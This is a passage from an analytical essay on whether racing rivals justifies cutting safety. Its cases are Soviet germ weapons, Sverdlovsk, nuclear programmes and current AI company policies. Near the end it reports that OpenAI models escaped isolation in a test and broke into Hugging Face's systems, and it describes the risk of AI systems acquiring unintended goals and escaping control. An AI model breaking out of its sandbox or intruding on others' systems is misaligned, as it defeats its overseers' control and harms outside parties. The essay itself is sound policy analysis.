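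Meselson and others also argued that by perfecting germ weapons, American scientists would show poorer countries how to threaten a superpower. Nuclear weapons were so expensive that few countries could build them, which suited the United States, but germ weapons were much cheaper. The United States therefore had more to gain from discouraging germ weapons than from leading in them. This reverses premise 2 of the race argument, because here the first mover's work mainly benefits its followers.

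The decision also involved some political vanity. The day after the announcement, Nixon had Kissinger tell the White House staff that his predecessor, Lyndon Johnson, could never have achieved it.

Nixon's advisers did not assume that the Soviet Union would also give up biological weapons. Their report included a section on Soviet programmes, and the Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* lists a briefing on the same subject by CIA director Richard Helms. Nixon still renounced the weapons without asking for anything in return. He could accept premise 4, that the rival would go ahead anyway, because he did not think a matching stockpile would make Americans safer.

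The renunciation still allowed defensive research under the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), and Wampler notes that this research could include studying offensive uses where defence required it. The army destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972, but the CIA kept a small collection of germs and toxins in violation of the president's order, as a Senate inquiry revealed in 1975.

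### What the Convention bans

Britain proposed a treaty against biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union resisted until 1971 because it wanted to deal with chemical weapons at the same time. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have no protective or other peaceful justification. They also may not have weapons or equipment designed to use germs or toxins for hostile purposes, or help anyone else obtain any of these. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans the use of biological weapons in war.

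CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) explains the principle behind the ban, which specialists call the general purpose criterion. Anything relevant to the Convention is illegal unless somebody holds it for a permitted purpose, in a type and amount that fit that purpose. A laboratory may keep a little of a dangerous germ to test a vaccine, but if it keeps far more than any vaccine test could need, its government is breaking the Convention. Because the ban depends on purpose, it covers germs that nobody has yet discovered. However, a laboratory's purpose is much harder for a visitor to establish than physical facts such as the number of freezers.

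The Convention provides for no inspections. Milton Leitenberg, an arms control scholar at the University of Maryland and a co-author of the standard history of the Soviet programme, writes in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014) that American and Soviet negotiators deleted the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site verification. Those verification provisions were modest and dealt mainly with inquiries after a complaint. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

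The Soviet government refused foreign inspectors throughout most of the Cold War, and many Western experts doubted that inspectors could tell a vaccine factory from a weapons factory. American officials also had little reason to press for inspections. They thought germ weapons were nearly useless, which made it easy to renounce them. For the same reason, they were not very worried that somebody might cheat, and they were careless about the treaty.

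### What the Soviet Union built

The Soviet programme dates from 1928, when Germany was not yet an enemy and, according to Leitenberg, no other country had one. At the end of 1971 the Communist Party's Central Committee, under Leonid Brezhnev, approved its expansion. When Soviet diplomats signed the Convention the following April, the government had already decided to break it.

Much of the new work went on inside Biopreparat, which presented itself as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. CISSM, the University of Maryland centre where Leitenberg works, describes Biopreparat's secret task, code-named Ferment, as using genetic engineering to make harmful strains that had never existed in nature. The ministries of defence, agriculture and health had their own parts of the programme. Together, Biopreparat and the ministries had 40 to 50 research, development and production sites. At least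 seven or eight were standby factories, which would begin making weapons if the leadership expected a major war.

### Why the Soviet leadership expanded the programme

One explanation is that Soviet leaders thought the Americans were lying. Wampler lists several things that could have encouraged this suspicion, including the CIA's secret stock and the American decision to continue classified defensive research. A retired American general had also written in 1964 that germs could halt a Soviet attack on Western Europe. If Soviet leaders reasoned this way, the expansion would be a case of the security dilemma.

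Some of this evidence came too late to have started the Soviet expansion. The Senate inquiry exposed the CIA's stock in 1975, more than three years after the Central Committee's decision, though the exposure could have hardened Soviet suspicion. Leitenberg adds that Soviet intelligence never found a site for the supposed American programme. Officials in Moscow may have believed in it anyway, since a government hiding its own programme behind a drug company would naturally suspect others of doing the same.

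American intelligence officers deliberately made the suspicion worse. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Moscow false information about American chemical and biological research, hoping to mislead Soviet scientists. After Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. The White House and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the operation, which Leitenberg calls "incomprehensibly foolish", ended by the middle of that year.

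Historians disagree about how much damage the deception did. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat who became a Cold War historian, argued in 2000 that it had helped persuade Soviet leaders to expand their programme. Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas were more cautious in their 2012 history. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes their view that the deception "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* summarises the book as arguing that the campaign may have reinforced a belief the Soviets already held. In 2014, Leitenberg interviewed former officials and scientists from the programme and concluded that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the Convention.

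Both positions could be partly right, since the deception may have enlarged one branch of a programme that would have existed without it. But the evidence is thin on both sides. The Central Committee papers that reached Western historians never mention the deception, but they cover only 1986 to 1992 and are unlikely to settle what Brezhnev's circle thought in 1971. Former officials were recalling events from decades earlier and may never have known what their superiors had read.

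The fear of falling behind in science is easier to document. Stalin had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, and Soviet biology had still not recovered when Western laboratories were learning to move genes between organisms. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist at the Soviet Academy of Sciences, persuaded military and party leaders that molecular biology could produce new weapons. As a result, Soviet biologists gained money, foreign equipment and modern laboratories that they would have struggled to get for peaceful research. Soviet scientists attended the 1975 Asilomar meeting, where biologists agreed on precautions for gene-splicing, while their government was recruiting molecular biologists for weapons work.

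Leitenberg attributes the programme's survival to a small group of senior academicians, the General Staff directorate in charge of it, and officials of the commission that ran the arms industry. Their jobs and budgets depended on it. These interests probably do more to explain why the programme survived than why it began. They also help to explain why Mikhail Gorbachev did not close it, though he gave up far more important nuclear weapons. Leitenberg writes that military officials habitually lied to Gorbachev and the Politburo, although Gorbachev certainly knew that the programme existed.

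A combination of scientific backwardness and the ambitions of the people who promised to overcome it most likely explains the Soviet programme. Suspicion of the Americans made the programme easier to defend. Leitenberg's observation that almost every line of Soviet research after 1972 had a counterpart in the American programme before 1969 supports this explanation, because it shows Soviet scientists still trying to catch up with work the United States had abandoned.

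A government is in a race only if it would slow down when its rival stopped. The Soviet Union sped up its biological weapons programme after the United States ended its own, so by this test it was not racing. Soviet leaders may have believed they were in a race, but they had other reasons for the programme. In 1971 an official in Moscow could have sincerely believed all five premises of the race argument and been wrong about the first.

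### The release at Sverdlovsk

On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a city of more than a million people in the Urals. At least 66 people died over the following weeks. Wampler calls it the deadliest accident in any Cold War germ weapons programme.

Local doctors did not know what they were treating, and several at first thought it was pneumonia. The pathologist Faina Abramova identified anthrax about ten days after the release, and officials began vaccinating residents mid-month. Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat bought from unofficial sellers, and the KGB took the hospital records. When the United States asked questions in 1980, Moscow repeated the story about meat, and in 1988 Soviet doctors toured American institutions to present it.

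Anthrax infects cattle in the region, and people can catch it from meat. Meselson, who investigated the outbreak first for the American government and then independently, said in the 1980s that the Soviet explanation was plausible. In May 1992, Russian President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party's chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, told a newspaper that the military had caused the outbreak.

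Meselson took a team to the city that June. Its members established what had happened in several steps, and published the result in the journal Science in 1994:

1. They obtained an official list of the dead, which the authorities had used to compensate families, and checked it against gravestones and surviving medical notes.
2. The sociologist Jeanne Guillemin interviewed relatives about where each victim had lived, worked and spent the first days of April.
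3. The team marked the victims' daytime locations on a map. Nearly all lay in a narrow strip that ran from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city, about four kilometres away.
4. Weather records from the airport showed that the wind had blown steadily along that strip on Monday 2 April, and not on the other days that could fit.
5. Sheep and cattle had died of anthrax in villages further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres from the laboratory.

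Abramova and her colleague Lev Grinberg supplied the remaining evidence. They had kept tissue samples and notes hidden from the KGB for 13 years, and these showed that the victims had breathed the bacteria in. Eating infected meat usually causes illness in the gut, and it would not have produced cases along the path of the wind.

The map shows where the spores came from and when, but not what went wrong inside the building. The best-known account comes from Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992. He wrote that a worker had removed a blocked air filter and left a note, that the worker's supervisor did not record the removal in the official log, and that the next shift started the equipment without a filter. Alibek was not there and was repeating what colleagues had told him. The Russian military has not released its own records.

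### Haste, secrecy or poor practice

If Alibek is right, the immediate cause was poor practice. A well-run laboratory would have had an alarm, or equipment that could not start without its filter, so that one missing line in a logbook would not be enough to expose a city. Making weapons in a crowded city was also a bad idea, even with the filter in place.

There is less evidence of haste. The laboratory worked in shifts, which suggests pressure to produce, but no one has produced an order to hurry or evidence that a deadline led staff to skip a check. The Americans had ended production a decade earlier, so any hurry came from the Soviets' own production targets. Even without a deadline, a race can weaken safety by persuading leaders to build a dangerous plant they would not otherwise have wanted.

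Secrecy was the main reason the accident became a disaster. Many victims did not fall ill for more than a week, and a few remained well for about six weeks. Had the army warned the city's doctors on the first day, antibiotics would probably have saved some of them. But the army could not explain why the city needed antibiotics without admitting to a weapon that its government had promised not to make. Because of the secrecy, no outside inspector had examined the building before the release, and other laboratories could not openly learn from the accident afterwards. Secrecy was also a problem in the Shanghai gene-editing trial, though hiding a hospital's embarrassment is much less serious than hiding a banned weapon.

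The risk at Sverdlovsk fell mostly on people in the Soviet Union, although none of the victims had agreed to it. This was partly luck, because anthrax rarely spreads from person to person. Smallpox does, and in 1971 an outbreak in the Soviet port of Aralsk, on the Aral Sea, killed three people before officials closed off the city and vaccinated its residents. A former Soviet health official later blamed a weapons test on an island in that sea, but other specialists think the evidence does not prove this. If he was right, the programme had already come close to spreading smallpox to countries that knew nothing about it.

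### What the programme gained

The Soviet Union had no rival in offensive biological weapons for about two decades. If being first is worth taking risks for, that lead should have brought the Soviet Union visible benefits.

Leitenberg, Zilinskas and Kuhn (2012) write in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* that the Soviet Union spent billions of rubles on research that "added nothing to the country's security". After 18 years of trying to engineer new strains, it still had only older, unmodified ones in its stockpile in 1990. The weapons could reach Europe and China but not the continental United States, apart from Alaska. Against Europe, they would have added little to the Soviet Union's nuclear weapons and large conventional armies.

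The Soviet weapons also could not deter anybody, because a government cannot threaten an enemy with a weapon it denies having. They could only have worked as a surprise in a war that would probably have become nuclear. Soviet leaders seem to have doubted the weapons' value. Politburo papers show that by November 1986 the leaders were discussing a plan to destroy the stocks and keep the rest of the programme.

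The programme damaged trust in Moscow. A senior scientist defected to Britain in October 1989 and revealed its scale. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and diplomats raised the programme with the Soviet government on as many as fifteen occasions, while Gorbachev was seeking Western help with German reunification and food shortages. Gorbachev kept denying it. Yeltsin admitted it in 1992 and promised to end it. In September that year Russia agreed to open its military sites, but its negotiators dragged out the talks on visits until they collapsed in 1996.

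Protection against a germ attack consists mostly of vaccines, detection and the ability to retaliate, and the Soviet Union had ample means of retaliation. This weakens what would be the defence of the programme, that it insured the country against American cheating. In terms of the regulator's inequality, the Soviet government raised its chance of being first to near certainty, but the value of being first was close to zero, and the added harm included 66 deaths.

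The United States lost nothing identifiable by renouncing biological weapons. The Soviet Union did go ahead, so premise 4 was true, but the race argument still failed because premises 2 and 5 were false. This was not obvious at the time, and Americans were lucky that nobody tested it in a war. Genetic engineering has advanced a great deal since 1990, so the weakness of Soviet weapons is not a reliable guide to what a similar programme could achieve now.

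### Why defensive research still raises suspicion

The Soviet case showed governments that defensive research can hide a weapons programme. Satellite images can reveal a new high-containment laboratory, but not whether the work inside is defensive. In October 2024, for example, The Washington Post published images of a large expansion at a military laboratory outside Moscow that had belonged to the Soviet programme. Russian officials describe its work as defence against infectious disease.

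The State Department's 2025 compliance report accused Russia of running an offensive programme that had "continued and evolved" from the Soviet one, and raised concerns about Chinese research on toxins and drug-based agents (The Washington Times, 2025). The same part of the report also examines North Korea and Iran (U.S. State Department, 2025). Leitenberg and Zilinskas were less certain about Russia in 2012, when they wrote that its military might be keeping parts of an offensive programme or that the situation might be "better than might be feared". No outsider had seen the three military laboratories. President Vladimir Putin added to the doubts that year by including "genetic" weapons among those that Russia should develop. Leitenberg says that two years later Putin had neither withdrawn nor explained the remark.

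In 2022 Russia made an accusation of its own, that the United States was supporting military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories. The American funding came from a programme that secures dangerous materials in former Soviet countries. It had done the same in Russia for years, so Russian officials knew it well. They rejected the explanations that American and Ukrainian experts gave at a formal meeting in September 2022, then took the complaint to the Security Council, where only China voted with them. The accusation looks more like wartime propaganda than real fear. But without inspectors, a government can easily make such a charge, and no neutral body can clear the accused.

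Greater openness about defensive work would help, but a full account of which germs a country's vaccines fail against would be useful to an attacker. Members of the Convention exchange yearly declarations about their laboratories, but the declarations are voluntary in practice, and nobody checks them.

### Talks on verifying the Convention

Governments negotiated a binding inspection protocol during the 1990s, but the George W. Bush administration rejected it in July 2001. According to Wampler, the administration doubted that inspectors could detect violations and feared that they would expose defensive research and companies' secrets. The subject then stayed off the formal agenda for two decades.

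In 2022 the members set up a working group to strengthen the Convention, with verification as one of its seven topics. The group's rules require consensus, so any member can block the result. The American position seemed to shift in September 2025, when President Donald Trump promised the United Nations "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) reported the promise and treated it as an opportunity. However, The Trench's *A very thin gruel indeed* points out that neither the White House nor the State Department published a plan.

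By February 2026 the working group's members had agreed that a new group on compliance and verification should start after the next review conference, in 2027, but they disagreed about what it should examine. The United States wanted it to concentrate on the articles that ban weapons and require their destruction. Many others wanted it to cover more, and some wanted to include the article that promises members access to peaceful technology. Governments also argued over whether the group should consider "possible legally-binding measures". Some think verification is meaningless unless it is binding, while others want to explore voluntary measures alongside a binding core.

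CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) follows the August talks day by day. The United States again questioned the words "legally-binding", and Russia and Iran had raised objections in several recent sessions. The hardest dispute was over trade. Exporting countries want to decide for themselves which materials and equipment to sell, while importing countries want a way to challenge refusals. By the end of the week, negotiators had at least provisionally agreed on 93.5 per cent of the text, but none of it counts until they agree on all of it. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had chaired the 2022 conference, warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) also questioned whether the progress was enough.

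The last session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with five days to finish. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, reminded delegates that they still had no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). An agreement that week would create a group to discuss verification from 2027. Inspections would need a further agreement and probably several more years.

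## How far nuclear weapons and artificial intelligence are parallel cases

The Soviet Union led the world in biological weapons for about two decades and gained almost nothing from it. Nuclear weapons are a harder case for critics of the race argument, because they worked, and in 1942 it was plausible that coming second would mean losing a world war. Many officials now talk about artificial intelligence (AI) in similar terms. People who want to speed up biotechnology draw on both the nuclear and AI cases, so it matters how closely either one resembles gene editing or pathogen research.

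### The German bomb

Albert Einstein, Leo Szilard, Enrico Fermi and most of the other scientists who pressed the United States to build an atomic bomb feared that Nazi Germany was building one. They had good reason to worry, because chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in 1938 and Germany still had some of the world's best physicists.

Germany never made a serious attempt to build an atomic bomb. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, recounts that in June 1942 the armaments minister, Albert Speer, and the physicists in the German programme thought a bomb would take three to four years, too long to affect the war. Germany needed the materials and workers for other weapons, and Hitler decided against a crash programme. The Manhattan Project, which the United States began that summer, used 0.4 per cent of American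 economic output in 1944 and had no competitor for nearly all of its existence.

Premise 1 of the race argument was therefore false, but the scientists were still reasonable to act on it, as the article accepts. Suppose an adviser in 1942 had put the chance of a serious German programme at only one in ten. A Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been so terrible that even this chance justified spending a great deal of money to prevent it. A state can therefore have good grounds for hurrying even when it is unsure whether it is in a race. This supports the race argument, although in 1942 it justified spending money, which is different from skipping a safety step.

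The Manhattan Project continued after its scientists had lost their original reason for hurrying, the fear that Germany would build a bomb first. In November 1944 an American intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, left the project soon afterwards because its purpose had gone, but almost all his colleagues stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, ten weeks before the first test explosion, and by then the project had other purposes, such as defeating Japan and gaining an advantage over the Soviet Union.

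The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists also counts the Soviet bomb among the harms of the Manhattan Project, since without the project Soviet spies would have had no secrets to steal. Einstein and Szilard both came to regret their part in starting it. But someone would probably have built a bomb eventually, and nobody can say whether a later start would have made the world safer.

### The missile gap

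In the late 1950s many American experts believed that the Soviet Union had a large lead in intercontinental missiles and might use it to launch a surprise attack. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war plans at the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the Air Force, shared this belief and tried frantically to close the gap. In 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the Soviet force at four missiles, all at one site, while the United States had about forty.

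The mistake was understandable. The Soviet Union had tested an intercontinental missile before the United States did, and its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. A government that wants to look strong may want its rival to believe in a race. The US Army and Navy doubted the Air Force's figures, but officials sidelined them. The error lasted until American satellites began photographing Soviet territory in August 1960, and the government then kept the true numbers secret for years. Meanwhile, the United States went on building its own missiles. Because intercontinental missiles arrive within half an hour, a president now has only minutes to decide how to respond to a warning of attack.

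Some analysts deny that the Cold War was an arms race. *A Misleading Metaphor* (Costlow, Peters and Balzer, 2023) cites two classified American studies from the period, which found that each superpower responded to the other slowly, selectively and sometimes not at all. According to interviews with former Soviet officials, the Soviet build-up happened mainly because the commission that ran the arms industry wanted to keep its factories steadily busy. The commission also helped to keep the Soviet germ weapons programme going. China kept a small arsenal for half a century while the superpowers built tens of thousands of warheads, then began to expand it rapidly after the American stockpile had shrunk by more than 80 per cent.

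Costlow and his co-authors work at think tanks that favour stronger American nuclear forces, and they want to persuade readers that building more would not provoke Russia or China. Their evidence doesn't fully support this, because warhead counts leave out other things that might worry Beijing, such as American missile defences, about which Chinese officials have complained for years. But they make a strong case that the superpowers often did not meet the third condition for a race, that each side responds to the other's progress. If a rival builds for its own reasons, American restraint may not stop it, in line with premise 4. But then the United States also need not match the rival's pace, because the two are not in a shared contest where it could lose its place through a year's delay.

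### The ignition of the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might set fire to the air. Nitrogen makes up about four fifths of the atmosphere, and two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy if they collide fast enough. Robert Oppenheimer, who was leading the design work, took the danger seriously enough to travel to Michigan to tell his superior, Arthur Compton.

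Teller's colleague Hans Bethe soon calculated that it would not happen. The reasoning, which Teller and two co-authors set out more fully in a secret report in 1946, ran roughly like this:

1. An explosion heats a region of air so much that some of its nitrogen fuses.
2. The fusion releases heat. If it heats the surrounding air faster than the region cools, the burning spreads.
3. Very hot gas also loses energy as radiation, which escapes from the region.
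4. The physicists did not know exactly how readily nitrogen fuses, so they assumed a rate at the very top of the plausible range.
5. They compared the energy gained with the energy lost at every temperature. The losses were always larger. In the worst case, at temperatures far beyond anything a planned bomb could reach, they were larger by about 60 per cent.

Even then the report called for further work, because the argument was complicated and the experimental data were poor.

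Compton later said he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the world had been more than about three in a million. Bethe objected that there had never been any such chance to estimate. Taken at face value, Compton's limit was strict. About 2.3 billion people were alive, so a risk of three in a million amounts to some 7,000 expected deaths, fewer than the war killed on an average day. Counting the people who would have been born later is a reason to set the limit lower still. Compton also wrote that it would have been better to live as slaves of the Nazis than to run a real chance of ending humanity. He was rejecting premise 5, that losing is worse than the added risk, at a time when he believed losing meant a Nazi bomb.

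### Mayak

The Soviet Union made the plutonium for its first bomb at Mayak, a secret complex in the southern Urals supervised by Lavrenty Beria, Stalin's security chief. When leaks shut down the first reactor early in 1949, the managers had workers pull out the irradiated fuel for reuse rather than wait for fresh uranium, and many of the workers received enormous doses of radiation.

From 1949 the plant also poured liquid radioactive waste into the Techa, a small river that villagers drank from, and nobody warned them. About 95 per cent of the radioactivity was released between March 1950 and November 1951, after the Soviet Union had tested its first bomb and ended the American monopoly. The plant later stored its most dangerous waste in cooled underground tanks. On 29 September 1957 a tank whose cooling had failed dried out and exploded, and the cloud contaminated a strip of land about 300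 kilometres long. Over the next two years the authorities moved some 10,000 people out of their villages. The Soviet government did not admit the accident until 1989.

Mayak is good evidence that races push states to cut safety. Stalin wanted a bomb quickly because the Americans had one, and his officials accepted harm to workers and villagers to get it. It is weaker evidence that cutting safety achieved anything. Recovering the fuel may have brought the first test forward, but most of the waste dumping came too late to help.

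The United States, like the Soviet Union, sometimes put speed ahead of safety in making nuclear weapons. At Hanford, the plant in Washington State that made the Manhattan Project's plutonium, used fuel was left to cool before it was dissolved so that its radioactive iodine could decay. Operators shortened the cooling to save time, and hundreds of thousands of curies of iodine drifted over nearby farms. American officials told the people downwind nothing until 1986.

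The ignition check and the iodine releases belonged to the same programme, so nationality can't explain why its leaders studied one danger and accepted the other. One difference is that a burning atmosphere would have killed the physicists, their families and the president, while the iodine fell on farming families and the waste at Mayak fell on villagers, none of whom had a say. In both countries the risk fell mostly on the state's own people, but not on those who made the decision.

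The other difference is that checking the fusion rates delayed nothing, because a few theorists could do it while everyone else carried on. Letting fuel cool for longer, or treating waste before releasing it, would have slowed the output of plutonium. A hurried programme is most likely to accept a risk that harms outsiders and takes time to reduce. The hospital committee in Shanghai faced something similar when it approved the girl's treatment without the monkey data.

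### What the American monopoly was worth

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 until August 1949. It used two against Japan, and historians still argue about whether the bombs or the Soviet declaration of war did more to cause the surrender. The monopoly probably reassured Western Europe, where the United States had few troops left and the Soviet Union had many.

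The American monopoly on atomic bombs gave Washington little power to make Stalin do anything. Communists took over Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and that June the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. The United States sent bombers to Britain as a warning, but they were not equipped to carry atomic bombs. The United States had only 13 atomic bombs in the middle of 1947, and by the time it had hundreds, the Soviet Union had also built atomic bombs.

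American officials also misjudged how long their nuclear monopoly would last. In July 1949 the CIA thought 1953 was the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one the following month. Soviet spies had supplied the design of the American plutonium bomb, which probably saved the Soviet program a year or two.

In 1946 the United States tried to exchange its nuclear lead for lasting safety by proposing the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would own the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry everywhere and the Americans would eventually give up their bombs. The Soviet Union rejected it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, reports one common explanation, that Moscow saw the plan as a way to lock in American dominance. The treaty that limits the spread of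 nuclear weapons succeeded only later, once each superpower could destroy the other. If that account is right, a country may have trouble getting its rival to sign a safety agreement when it is furthest ahead.

### Racing as official American policy on AI

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as the most capable people. President Donald Trump has said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" His administration called its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race* and promised to dismantle what it regards as unnecessary regulatory barriers.

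*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) collects these statements and points out that American policy is less consistent than the statements suggest. Washington has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced computer chips to China. A government that believed its survival depended on reaching AGI first would probably not let its rival buy the chips needed to develop it.

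### What AI companies promise about their rivals

Several AI companies' safety policies take their competitors' actions into account. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause.

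The condition about overall risk is a more careful version of premise 4, which says that relaxing adds little danger if a rival has already created it. In the regulator's inequality, OpenAI promises to relax only when R, the added harm, is close to zero. The condition about staying more protective prevents an endless slide, since a company with such a clause must remain more careful than its rival. But the company may still lower its standards to just above those of the most careless developer, which gives that developer a lot of influence over everyone else's standards.

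Google DeepMind similarly said in the February 2025 edition of its safety framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

Anthropic once promised to stop training more powerful models if it could not make them safe. It dropped that promise in February 2026. One executive said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, Anthropic argues that if one company paused while others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and careful companies would lose the ability to do safety research. The company now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry.

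The policy also contains commitments that depend on competitors. They concern "highly capable" models, which can replace a company's own AI researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress:

- If Anthropic is about to have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.
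- If a competitor adopts a better precaution that Anthropic could copy for about the same cost or less, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

None of these commits Anthropic to a delay when a close competitor has weak safeguards or safeguards of unknown quality, which is when the race argument is most tempting. The company says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by AI governance researchers, notes that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing protections, although the analysts' first reaction to the change was rather negative.

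The question may soon be practical. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told American financial regulators on 10 November that it had met its threshold for automated research. The company based this on what it expects from future models and does not think its newest released model has met the threshold.

These policies also affect biotechnology directly. Anthropic's list of dangerous abilities includes helping people with basic scientific training make biological weapons and doing the work of the few specialists who could design new ones. A company that relaxed its safeguards against these abilities because a rival had done so would add to a risk that everyone shares.

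### Pauses in the middle of a race

The companies' behaviour in 2026 was more cautious than their policies required. In August, OpenAI halted some of its training work and kept its largest planned run of one type on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons. The company's upcoming model Astra might have crossed its most serious threshold for hacking ability, and other OpenAI models had escaped isolation during an internal test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also began rewriting its safety framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

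Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accepted that the shift towards safety would have drawbacks but thought it worthwhile (Bloomberg, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*, 2026). In September the company paused training and evaluation of its most powerful model. On 30 November Anthropic announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). Anthropic had also delayed the first stage of training its next generation by six weeks.

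These pauses are evidence against the claim that competition always makes rivals cut safety. But they are limited evidence of restraint, because OpenAI acted after its models had broken into other people's computers, and a company can accept a pause of a few weeks more easily than one of a few years.

Anthropic and OpenAI both want rules that would also bind their competitors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for a shared limit on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, which the industry would raise as it became more confident in its safety methods. They argued that common standards would keep careful companies from falling behind.

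One obstacle is that an agreement among competitors to slow down could break antitrust rules, as Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development* pointed out. Another is measurement. OpenAI suggested basing the limit on how well a model predicts text, but its chief scientist admitted that this measure would be hard to compare across companies and misses some improvements in reasoning, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. OpenAI's published figures come from its own internal code, so outsiders cannot check them.

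The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is a modest example of rivals accepting the same terms. A commitment puts a company at less of a disadvantage when its rivals make it too. For example, if every company had to hire an outside auditor, none would fall behind the others by doing so. But the companies made their commitments to one government, so the accord does not limit competition between the United States and China.

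### Three dangers of racing to superintelligence

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would be dangerous for three reasons.

The United States might lose a race with China, since at most one country can come first. If racing provokes China into a contest it would not otherwise have joined, the United States raises the chance of the outcome it fears, China coming first.

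A race could also lead to war. Governments might hand more of their nuclear decisions to machines to save time. They would also find it hard to judge who was ahead, because abilities can't be counted by satellite as missiles can, so each side might think it would win a war. A state that feared a rival was about to gain a permanent advantage might attack first. The authors doubt that this is likely at present, since both countries have nuclear weapons and most politicians do not take superintelligence seriously, but they think the risk could grow if one side's systems were visibly improving themselves. Taiwan, which makes many of the world's most advanced chips, is already a likely place for a conflict.

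The third danger, which they consider the worst, is that humans could lose control of the technology. Training rewards a system for what it does, but its trainers cannot see why it does it, so a very capable system could turn out to have goals its makers never intended. Making such a system safe takes longer than just making it, so in a race the developer that skips the extra work has an advantage. If control failed, everybody would suffer, no matter who was first, which makes this risk closer to the feared ignition of the atmosphere than to the waste at Mayak.

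The three authors argue that China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks that people connected with the United States have constructed almost the whole story of a race. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies that would benefit from it. The authors say they are judging by public behaviour, which is the weak point of their argument, since the Soviet Union didn't talk publicly about its germ weapons either. However, a secret superintelligence project would need enormous data centres, which are much harder to hide than a laboratory.

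### The best case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential argument for racing in June 2024. He accepted that superintelligence is dangerous and saw that danger as a reason for the United States to get far ahead. A country with a comfortable lead can use part of it for safety work, which it cannot do with a rival close behind. The lead could also help the United States negotiate an international safety agreement. Aschenbrenner also feared that a dictatorship with superintelligence could make its rule permanent.

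This argument is much better than the adviser's for dropping a toxicity study, because it treats safety as the reason to be ahead. It is also consistent with the models in which a leader with a bigger advantage can take more precautions. Anthropic's promise to delay while it is clearly ahead follows the same logic.

Rendall and his co-authors reply that Aschenbrenner's plan would work only if China let the United States pull ahead without attacking it, and then accepted American terms or gave way to force. The American government would have to be willing to use its lead to improve safety, though the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be under control. An American monopoly could also help a would-be dictator at home.

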